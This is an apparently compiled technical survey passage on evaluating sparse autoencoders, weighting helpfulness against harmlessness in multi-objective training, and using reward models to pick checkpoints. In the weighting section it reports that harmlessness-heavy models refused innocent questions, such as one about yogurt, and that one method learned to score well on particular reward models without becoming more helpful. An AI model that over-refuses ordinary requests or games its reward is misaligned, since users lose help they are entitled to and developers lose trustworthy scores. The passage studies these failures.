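ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W and b. Researchers call each entry of h a latent. They hope each latent corresponds to one feature of the language model, so that they can label the latent by reading the texts that activate it, or change the model's behaviour by switching it off. These researchers are the users here, and they want latents that are meaningful and useful.

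Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard training loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' magnitudes, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. This sum replaces L0, the number of active latents, because L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. λ is the weight on sparsity.

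Suppose an activation is the sum of four features at right angles to each other, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the autoencoder already has the four correct directions. For a feature of strength c, the loss is (c − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = c − λ/2, or at h = 0 if c − λ/2 is negative. The last column shows TopK, an alternative that has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

| λ | Active latents | Error with the penalty | Error with TopK |
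| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 17.50 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 26.25 | 14 |

Raising λ traces a Pareto front, because every drop in the number of active latents comes with a larger error. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) plots the same trade-off for real autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small. In the invented example, TopK dominates the penalised version at every level of sparsity, because the penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. At λ = 7, the penalised version records a feature of strength 4 as 0.5. Much of the work on new architectures has aimed to improve the front in this way.

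### Why a better front can mean worse features

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time. It would have a separate latent for each possible activation, so it would explain nothing.

Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes three. A latent for punctuation can split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In what researchers call absorption, a latent for female names can stop responding to "Lily" once a separate "Lily" latent exists, because activating both would be less sparse. An autoencoder can also learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

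Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that the correct autoencoder can be missing from the Pareto front. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time. Its mean squared error was 2.73. They also built an autoencoder by hand with exactly the right features. When limited to five active latents, it had an error of 4.88. The correct autoencoder was equally sparse but reconstructed worse, so it was dominated, like checkpoint D in the four-checkpoint example. The trained autoencoder achieved its lower error by mixing features that tend to occur together, so that one latent could partly account for several features.

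With 11 active latents allowed, training found the true features. The paper concludes that L0 has a correct value for a given model and data, and that it is too low in most commonly used autoencoders.

### What SAEBench compared

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven architectures, three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and between 20 and 1,000 active latents. Most of their conclusions concern the largest size on Gemma-2-2B. They used eight evaluations:

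| Evaluation | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x |
| Automated interpretability | Whether an AI judge can describe a latent and then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept such as French text |
| Absorption | How far other latents take over from the main latent for a word's first letter |
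| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier and spares the others |

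With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK (a variant of TopK that shares its budget of latents across a batch of inputs) had the best tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Although Matryoshka ranked fifth, it did best on five of the eight evaluations in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report an advantage of 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

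A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries of latents, and its loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. (A small extra term keeps latents from going permanently unused.) The smallest dictionary has no room for a "Lily" latent, so its latent for female names has to cover Lily too. A later latent can add detail, but the general one cannot leave a gap for it to fill without raising the error of the small dictionary. This constraint slightly worsens the final reconstruction, which is why Matryoshka looks mediocre on the front.

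Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but it worsened absorption and SCR for most architectures. Matryoshka generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. Its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work.

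Minegishi and colleagues found another mismatch using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and "space" between teeth. A good autoencoder's most active latent for the word should be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different if the meaning differs. Plain ReLU got the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, which researchers designed to improve the Pareto front. The test uses only the most active latent, which may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

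The best level of sparsity also depended on the task. Automated interpretability often improved with fewer active latents, while reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption improved with more. TPP and RAVEL did best with more than 400 active latents, and sparse probing and SCR sometimes did best at intermediate levels. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the evaluations into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. They suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a reasonable compromise, but a researcher who only wants to edit facts, as in RAVEL, has little reason to accept it.

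None of the eight evaluations involves asking interpretability researchers which autoencoder helped them most. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers may not reflect what researchers learn by examining latents by hand.

### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, audited six evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*: sparse probing, a larger version called sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Checking an evaluation against the truth requires known features, so the audit used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The generator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Features vary in frequency, some tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a parent feature, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

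The artificial data could test only sparse probing, SCR and TPP, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. Sae-probes uses the same basic method as sparse probing but applies it to 113 real datasets instead of five, so the artificial data can test its method but not its choice of datasets.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and measured each one's true quality by matching its latents to features and averaging how closely the directions in each pair agreed. The table gives the rank correlation between each evaluation and this measure. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The columns differ in how many latents the test used (for probing) or removed (for TPP and SCR).

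| Evaluation | 1 or 10 latents | 4 or 100 latents | 16 or 500 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing passed Chanin's test, which required an evaluation to track either of two measures of true quality. It tracked one, but its correlations with the other, which checks whether latents activate at the right times, ranged from −0.22 to +0.51 on the same tasks. Probing also stopped distinguishing good autoencoders from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly all autoencoders scored above 99% on single features, although the average match between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

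TPP's correlation with true quality was close to zero at its standard setting of ten latents. At every setting, TPP correlated better with quality when Chanin tested it on features that the autoencoders were too small to learn, which suggests that it was measuring something else. SCR looked acceptable at ten latents until Chanin added an autoencoder with perfect features, which scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better autoencoders tended to get lower SCR scores.

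Tests on Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed fell as Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens, as if training had made the autoencoders worse. Some scores also changed a lot when an evaluation was repeated with a new random seed. On TPP with 50 latents removed, one autoencoder averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to stand out from seed noise. On sae-probes with five latents, the average was 0.800 and a difference of 0.008 was enough.

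Similar autoencoders were hard to tell apart even with the better evaluations. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each and computed 34 scores for every one. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the variants: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of sae-probes, and one RAVEL score. Reconstruction error, the most repeatable measure available, ranked the four variants identically in all three repetitions, but the experiment with 50 known features shows that it can consistently favour the wrong autoencoder.

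A team that chose by SCR instead of reconstruction error would therefore have replaced one proxy with another, and at some settings would have done worse than choosing at random. A downstream benchmark is closer to what researchers want than a training loss is, but it still needs to be validated, as a reward model does.

### Do the remaining evaluations detect learning?

Chanin advises researchers to drop SCR and TPP, but those tests can detect a fault that most of the others miss. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working autoencoder so that its latents pointed in the wrong directions, SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The sparse probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857), and the sae-probes and automated interpretability scores did not change, because these three evaluations depend only on when latents activate. A researcher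 who drops SCR and TPP should therefore keep RAVEL or reconstruction error to check the decoder.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) conclude that high scores do not guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. When each decoder direction had to stay close to its random start, the automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and RAVEL scores were as good or better.

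However, the requirement that directions stay "close" to their starting points was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles), so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these latents had plenty of room to learn. With completely frozen decoders, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

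The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss. When the encoder's directions were frozen at random values, a single latent still identified concepts with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for a trained autoencoder and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

### How far artificial data can settle the question

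Failing on artificial data is stronger evidence against an evaluation than passing is evidence for it. The data is generated using the theory behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions which add up, so an evaluation that scores flawed autoencoders above a perfect one even there is hard to trust on a real model. An evaluation that passes might still fail on a real model, where some features may not be simple directions and nobody knows how many features there are or how often they occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that they did not think to include in the artificial data.

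Across four versions of the artificial data, made with different generator settings, SCR's correlation with true quality at ten latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin counts this against SCR, but three of the versions had only five trained autoencoders each, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0.00 to +1.00 on the same versions, and Chanin does not count the zero as a failure. SCR's low score for the perfect autoencoder is better evidence against it than this comparison.

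The reasoning is also somewhat circular. *SynthSAEBench* argues that it is realistic partly because Matryoshka does well on it despite poor reconstruction, as it does on SAEBench. The audit then uses the same artificial data to judge SAEBench's evaluations, including two that helped establish Matryoshka's lead.

Matryoshka's lead does not depend on those two, since it also did best on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, which the audit did not cover. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, its latents matched the true features best, while Matching Pursuit, an architecture that picks its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor features. But Korznikov and colleagues generated simpler artificial data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, on which Matryoshka recovered fewer than 10% of the features, about the same as BatchTopK and JumpReLU. TopK recovered 43%, although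 all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The architecture that finds the most true features therefore depends partly on what those features are like, which is still unknown for real language models.

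## Helpfulness and harmlessness weightings in multi-objective training

Unlike sparsity and reconstruction error, the helpfulness and harmlessness of a chat model's answer can't be calculated exactly, so developers usually train a reward model for each quality and use its scores as the training signal. The two scores often conflict, because refusing a request is an easy way to be harmless but isn't very helpful. Several recent methods postpone choosing a weighting by producing a family of models, one for each weighting. Researchers have mostly used reward models to judge which family is best. Of the five papers from 2025 and 2026 whose scoring this section compares, only one also reports human judgments, from twelve people.

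### Two rewards and a penalty

Let π be the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, x a prompt and y an answer. Write r₁ for the helpfulness score, r₂ for the harmlessness score and w for the weight on helpfulness. The model answers many prompts, both reward models score every answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase

E[w r₁(x, y) + (1 − w) r₂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

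where E is the average over prompts and answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, give the same objective for any number of rewards.

KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero if training has not changed the model and grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Developers penalise drift because reward models are trained on ordinary answers and may give high scores to strange ones. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

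Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write out the probabilities that would maximise this objective exactly:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp([w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂] / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a question about mixing cleaning products, with three possible answers and β = 0.2. The scores and starting probabilities are invented.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Start | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
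| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 20% | 56% | 12% | under 1% |
| Careful answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 40% | 42% | 64% | 27% |
| Blunt answer | 1 | 0 | 40% | 2% | 24% | 73% |

A smaller β would push nearly all the probability onto the answer with the highest weighted score, while a larger one would keep the probabilities closer to the starting column.

Real models behave very differently at the two extremes of the weighting. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each reward alone, using the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. Training only for helpfulness reduced the share of harmless answers from 69% to 39%. Training only for harmlessness raised that share to 99% but lowered the helpfulness score from 2.33 to −7.21.

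### Three ways to build a family

The direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting. Lee and colleagues did this for eleven weightings, from w = 0 to w = 1 in steps of 0.1, which took 102 GPU-hours (hours of work by one data-centre chip). If every run reached its optimum, no other model trained with the same penalty could beat the model trained for a given weighting at that weighting. In practice, runs stop short of the optimum. On HH-RLHF, another dataset of conversations, a model that Li and colleagues trained on both rewards scored 12.87 for helpfulness, higher than the 9.44 scored by the model they trained on helpfulness alone.

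Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs only one run per reward. The developer trains one copy of the starting model on helpfulness, which gives parameters θ₁, and another copy on harmlessness, which gives θ₂. For any w, the developer then calculates

θ(w) = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂

and uses the result as a model without further training. Lee and colleagues built such a family in 18.5 GPU-hours.

Averaging two models' parameters does not generally average their behaviour. For example, a network whose output is the product of two parameters gives 4 when they are 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, but 6.25 at the midpoint, where both are 2.5. The problem nearly disappears if training moves the parameters only slightly from a shared start: (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1) both give 4.2, and their midpoint gives 4.2025. This is why rewarded soups requires both models to have the same architecture and starting parameters. Even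 then, no training run has optimised the models in between.

A variant called Bone Soups trains each of the two models on an unequal mixture of both rewards. It was the strongest older method in Lee and colleagues' comparison on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions. But its Pareto front collapsed at some mixtures, including the one its developers recommended.

Developers can also train a single model that takes the weighting as an input. MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' own method, puts the weighting into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the program draws a weighting for each prompt and uses it in both the text and the reward, so the model learns to connect the two. Training took 9 GPU-hours. An older method, Rewards-in-Context, instead puts target scores into the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers that earned those scores.

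Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, feed the weighting into the parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the starting model and adds two small sets of trainable parameters called adapters. A layer with original parameters W₀ becomes

W(w) = W₀ + c[wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂],

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the adapters and c is a constant. The formula resembles a rewarded soup, but the adapters train together. At each step the program picks a w, mixes the adapters in that proportion, generates eight answers per prompt and scores them on both rewards. It then updates the adapters, using the same w to weight the scores. Each mixture that training visits therefore gets feedback on its own answers.

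### Comparing families by hypervolume

Papers usually compare families of models by hypervolume. With two scores, each model covers the rectangle between a fixed reference point and its pair of scores. The family's hypervolume is the total area its models cover, counting overlaps once.

Subtracting each loss from 1 gives the four invented checkpoints scores of (0.80, 0.40) for A, (0.58, 0.55) for B, (0.40, 0.80) for C and (0.55, 0.50) for D. With the reference point at (0, 0), C covers an area of 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. A adds the part of its rectangle to the right of C's, which is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, so A and C together have a hypervolume of 0.48. B is an unsupported point, but it still adds a strip above A's rectangle that is 0.18 wide and 0.15 high. The strip's area is 0.027, which brings the total to 0.507. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's, even though users liked D best.

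The choice of reference point can change the ranking. Measured from (0, 0), the family of A and C covers an area of 0.48, while B alone covers 0.319. Measured from (0.40, 0.40), A and C cover no area and B covers 0.027. Lee and colleagues put the reference point slightly below the worst scores of any method in the comparison, so adding one poor method can change every family's hypervolume. Karouzos and Aletras rescale the scores and measure from (0, 0).

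Hypervolume measures the whole family of models, so a developer who wants to ship one still needs a rule for picking it. It also doesn't measure how well a model suits the weighting a user asked for. Lee and colleagues also report the average weighted score, which evaluates each model at its own weighting. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, Panacea, an older method that builds the weighting into the parameters, had the lowest hypervolume of five methods (0.79) but the highest average weighted score (0.67). MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume (1.48) but only the third-highest average weighted score.

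### What the fronts are measured with

The scores used to compute a hypervolume often come from the same reward models that the method trained on. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) plots its fronts from such scores. Its model takes as input the index number of a "utility function", a learned formula for combining the scores. On the reward models' scores, its fronts generally lay outside those of rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context.

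Lee and colleagues checked how much such results depend on the scorer by rescoring every method's existing answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, apparently because it had learned to score well on two particular reward models instead of learning to be helpful and harmless.

The new scorers also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness reward. With a high weight on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while the new one gave them low scores. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both measures, though it had looked like a reasonable trade-off in the original plot.

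In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reward models with an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. Their method, PLC, reduces the penalty from one reward during training when an answer does well enough on the others. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights. GAPO is Li and colleagues' method, and two of the models were trained on a single reward. Each mean is calculated from the two scores beside it, because some of the paper's printed means do not match its scores.

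| Method | Helpful (reward model) | Harmless (reward model) | Mean | Helpful (AI judge) | Harmless (AI judge) | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLC | 1.93 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.50 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 0.70 | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42 | −0.10 | 0.66 | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Single reward, high harmlessness | −0.35 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 3.57 | 8.71 | 6.14 |
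| Single reward, high helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.23 | 0.34 | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| Rewarded soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | −0.39 | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

PLC came first with both scorers, but the single-reward model with high helpfulness ranked fifth with the reward models and second with the AI judge. The harmlessness reward model scored it far below the other single-reward model (−1.23 against 1.12), while the judge scored the two close together (8.47 against 8.71). Extra helpfulness therefore reduced harmlessness a lot by the reward models' scores but hardly at all by the judge's, and a developer who trusted the judge's scores would have much less reason to worry about the weighting.

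In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) trained with 4-billion-parameter reward models and used 32-billion-parameter ones as a cheaper substitute for human raters. Their method performed better only when the program generated four answers and kept the best. With a single answer, ordinary training on the weighted sum did at least as well.

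| Paper | Scorer | Did the ranking change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Training reward models; people, for two methods | No, the new method won with both |
| Lee and colleagues | Training reward models, then different ones | New method stayed first; Rewards-in-Context fell |
| Tan and colleagues | Reward models and an AI judge | New method stayed first; the order below it changed |
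| Takakura and colleagues | Larger reward models | Changed with the number of answers generated |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Reward and cost models; automatic checks for maths | Not tested, with one scorer per quality |

In all three papers that compared scorers, the new method won under every scorer. This is mildly reassuring, although each method's developers also chose the scorers. The older methods' rankings varied more from scorer to scorer.

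### The UC-MOA user study

Cheng and colleagues asked people to compare UC-MOA with Rewards-in-Context on a different pair of qualities, humour and helpfulness. They wrote five prompts that called for both:

- a funny explanation of quantum computing for a 12-year-old
- three tips for an anxious job applicant that also lighten the mood
- a humorous comparison of cats and dogs as pets
- help with a sourdough starter that will not rise, with some comedy
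- a witty email asking a roommate for the rent

Each method produced one answer per prompt. Twelve volunteers, none of them authors of the paper, saw the two answers side by side in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. Each volunteer voted once per prompt, for 60 votes. UC-MOA received 46 (76.7%) and Rewards-in-Context received 14. The volunteers' comments tended to praise answers that combined jokes with concrete advice.

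Cheng and colleagues report p < 0.001 from a binomial test, which assumes that the 60 votes are independent. They are not, because the twelve raters all judged the same five pairs of answers. One good answer about sourdough, for example, can win many votes. If all raters agreed on every pair, the study would have only five independent results, and even a 5–0 win would have a p-value of 0.06. The raters did not agree that closely, but if votes on the same pair had a correlation of just 0.2, the 60 votes would carry about as much information as 60 / (1 + 11 × 0.2), or 19, independent ones.

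The question put to raters was also ambiguous. The paper says that raters chose the answer that better satisfied both objectives, but its printed instructions describe a study of which responses people find more humorous, then ask raters to pick the answer they prefer. A vote could therefore mean that an answer was funnier, more useful or just better overall.

The result is still decent evidence that people would prefer UC-MOA's answers to these five prompts. It offers little guidance on choosing a weighting, because the study compared two methods rather than several points on one Pareto front. Nobody asked the raters how much humour they wanted, or showed them both a funnier and a more practical answer from the same family.

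### Whether moving the weight moves the answers

A family is useful only if changing w changes the answers in the intended direction. Tan and colleagues point out that the field has no accepted test of whether answers match a requested weighting. Karouzos and Aletras used two simple measures. The first is the range of each average score as w goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps, and the other is the number of reversals, which are steps where a quality's weight rises but its average score falls. These are their results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 1,354 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF:

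| Method | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Helpfulness reversals | Harmlessness reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpolated parameters | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighting in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3 | 2 |
| MOC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6 | 4 |
| Panacea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5 | 5 |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 0.08 | 7 | 5 |

If w had no effect and the scores varied at random, about five of the ten steps would be reversals. The last three methods, all of which take the weighting as an input, did no better. Karouzos and Aletras adapted these methods to their own training set-up, so the original versions might respond better to w. Karouzos and Aletras also count even tiny falls as reversals, which exaggerates the problem for a method whose scores hardly move.

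A method can fail this way and still have a high hypervolume. Karouzos and Aletras trained one version of LambdaMix with w fixed at 0.5. Its helpfulness score varied by only 0.12 over the full range of w, yet its hypervolume was 0.820, close to the 0.874 of normal LambdaMix and higher than that of any competing method. Because it performed well at every setting, a developer who wanted a single balanced model might be happy with it, but a user who changed w would notice almost no difference.

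LambdaMix worked best where a program could check the answers. In one test, the model had to solve school maths problems while following format instructions, such as a 40-word limit. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 increased accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the format instructions from 98% to 75%. Neither trend reversed as the weight rose.

Even when averages move smoothly, individual answers may not. Karouzos and Aletras give the example of a question about manipulative marketing techniques:

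| Weight on helpfulness | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Declines and suggests ethical marketing | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explains false scarcity, with a warning | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Explains price anchoring, with a caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Moving the weight from 0.5 to 1 would produce an answer that scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Users see one answer at a time, so a setting that works on average could still seem erratic to them.

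### Which weightings to train on

A model that takes the weighting as an input is trained on a sample of weightings, and the best way to sample them depends on the rewards. Lee and colleagues tried sampling mostly near the middle, evenly, or mostly near the extremes. Sampling near the middle worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness. It worked worst for humour and helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed, and sampling near the extremes restored the front.

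MAESTRO starts training by sampling weightings evenly. Before each update, it tests the current model on a small batch of prompts and weightings, then shifts the sampling towards weightings where the model's weighted reward is low. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's weighted score for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76 at its worst weighting, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.29 for rewarded soups, averaged over five repetitions.

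Lee and colleagues justify this approach by proving that training on the average reward can lower the reward at rare weightings. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted reward by Δ at 90% of the weightings and lowers it by Δ at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.9Δ − 0.1Δ = 0.8Δ, so ordinary training makes the change.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how many people want the neglected weightings and how much they lose. If training sampled weightings as often as users asked for them, the average score would be a reasonable target, and protecting the worst weighting would help a minority but make results worse for everyone else. Lee and colleagues tested on evenly spaced weightings, which may not match what users would ask for. A weighting can also score lowest because the two rewards conflict most there, in which case no amount of training on it would raise its score much.

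### Letting each user set the weight

If a family of models responds properly to changes in the weight, a developer can let users set it themselves. ChatGPT's personality settings are a coarser version of this. Letting users choose solves part of the problem of unknown weights, because someone who wants jokes and someone who wants plain instructions can both get what they ask for, and the developer doesn't have to average their tastes. The developer still has to choose a default for people who never change the setting.

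Few people know whether they want 70% or 80% helpfulness, so Cheng and colleagues also describe a way to infer the setting from examples. The user scores a few answers, and the program picks the utility function whose scores are closest to the user's. These functions don't have to be weighted sums, so they could represent someone who insists on a minimum level of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The user study did not test this feature.

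Takakura and colleagues let users choose among several answers, so they don't have to state a preference. Ordinary training on a weighted sum suits this poorly because it favours compromises. When Takakura and colleagues rewarded answers for being close to both 50 and 150 tokens long, with equal weights, ordinary training produced only medium-length answers, so people who wanted short or long ones had none to choose from.

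They also give a simple mathematical version. An answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. The best single compromise is y = 0.5, which gives each user a reward of 0.75 however many copies they see. A model that spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1 gives each user only 0.67 on average from one answer. But if each user sees two answers and picks the better one, the average rises to 0.83. This model is the best possible one when each user sees two answers.

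The harmlessness weight is poorly suited to free choice by users, because their choice may hurt other people. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight to get harmful answers, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. A developer who follows this advice still has to decide how far users can adjust the weight.

Letting users set the weights also cannot fix a bad reward. On HH-RLHF, a user who asked for more harmlessness would have got more refusals of questions like the one about yogurt.

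The weights also cannot add a quality that the rewards omit, just as no weighting of the two losses would have picked checkpoint D. Suppose the model could also respond to the cleaning question by asking which products the user has, and that this clarifying question scores 0.5 on both rewards, while the careful answer scores 0.7 on both. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the clarifying question relative to the careful answer by e⁻¹, or 0.37, whatever weight the user picks. If the two responses had equal scores on both rewards, training would not change their relative odds.

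Choosing among answers is more promising here, because people can judge an answer by qualities that no reward measures. But they can only choose from what the model writes. If one answer in ten asks the clarifying question, a user who sees four answers has a 34% chance of seeing it.

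## Reward models, AI judges and benchmarks as checkpoint selectors

People can compare a handful of answers, but a training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, so developers usually rely mainly on an automatic score to choose among them. For example, OpenAI picked its final InstructGPT models by reward-model score. Other teams use an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to grade answers, or average the results of many benchmarks. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well such scores work for choosing models, but they mostly compare one automatic score with another, not with users' judgments.

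### Seventeen reward models, one starting model

Developers can compare the accuracy of reward models on public benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and passes if it scores the good answer highest. A random guess would pass 25% of the time.

They then tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark produce better trained models. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each trained model's score was its average over nine automatic tests of skills such as maths and coding. The starting model scored 54.1. A comparison model scored 60.3 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and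 worse answers without a separate reward model.

Among poor reward models, benchmark scores roughly predicted which would train a better language model. Above that level, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models about as good as the comparison model, so a team choosing between reward models that scored 50 and 68 would have learned almost nothing from the difference.

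Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, often failing to improve the starting model. The largest drops came when the reward model and the language model had different origins. For example, training Tulu with a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave poor results, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty on drift from the starting model, and the gap remained.

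Malik and colleagues don't establish why origins matter, but part of the reason may be that the benchmark's answers come from 20 different models, while in PPO the reward model scores answers that all come from one. Benchmark accuracy also counts a correct ranking the same whether the better answer scores slightly higher or much higher. Malik and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the spread of scores among answers to one prompt affects training too. With their penalty of β = 0.05, the formula for the ideal trained model in the previous section multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^0.2, or 1.2, if its score is 0.01 higher, and by e^4, or 55, if it is 0.2 higher.

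Each of the 17 results is also the best checkpoint the team found across several training settings. This is a reasonable way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it hides how hard the good checkpoint was to find. A reward model that raises the average to 60 and then ruins the language model looks the same as one that raises it to 60 and keeps it there. Reporting only the best checkpoint also adds selection bias. This bias is unlikely to explain a six-point gain over the starting model, but it weakens the finding that the best PPO model beat the comparison model, because that PPO model was the best of 17 results that were each already the best of their own checkpoints.

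The benchmark was much better at predicting how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. In a larger experiment, Tulu generated 16 answers to every prompt in seven tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to find a reward model for choosing among finished answers, but if the reward model will be used to train another model, the developer should test it in the actual training set-up.

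### A top-ranked reward model with mixed results

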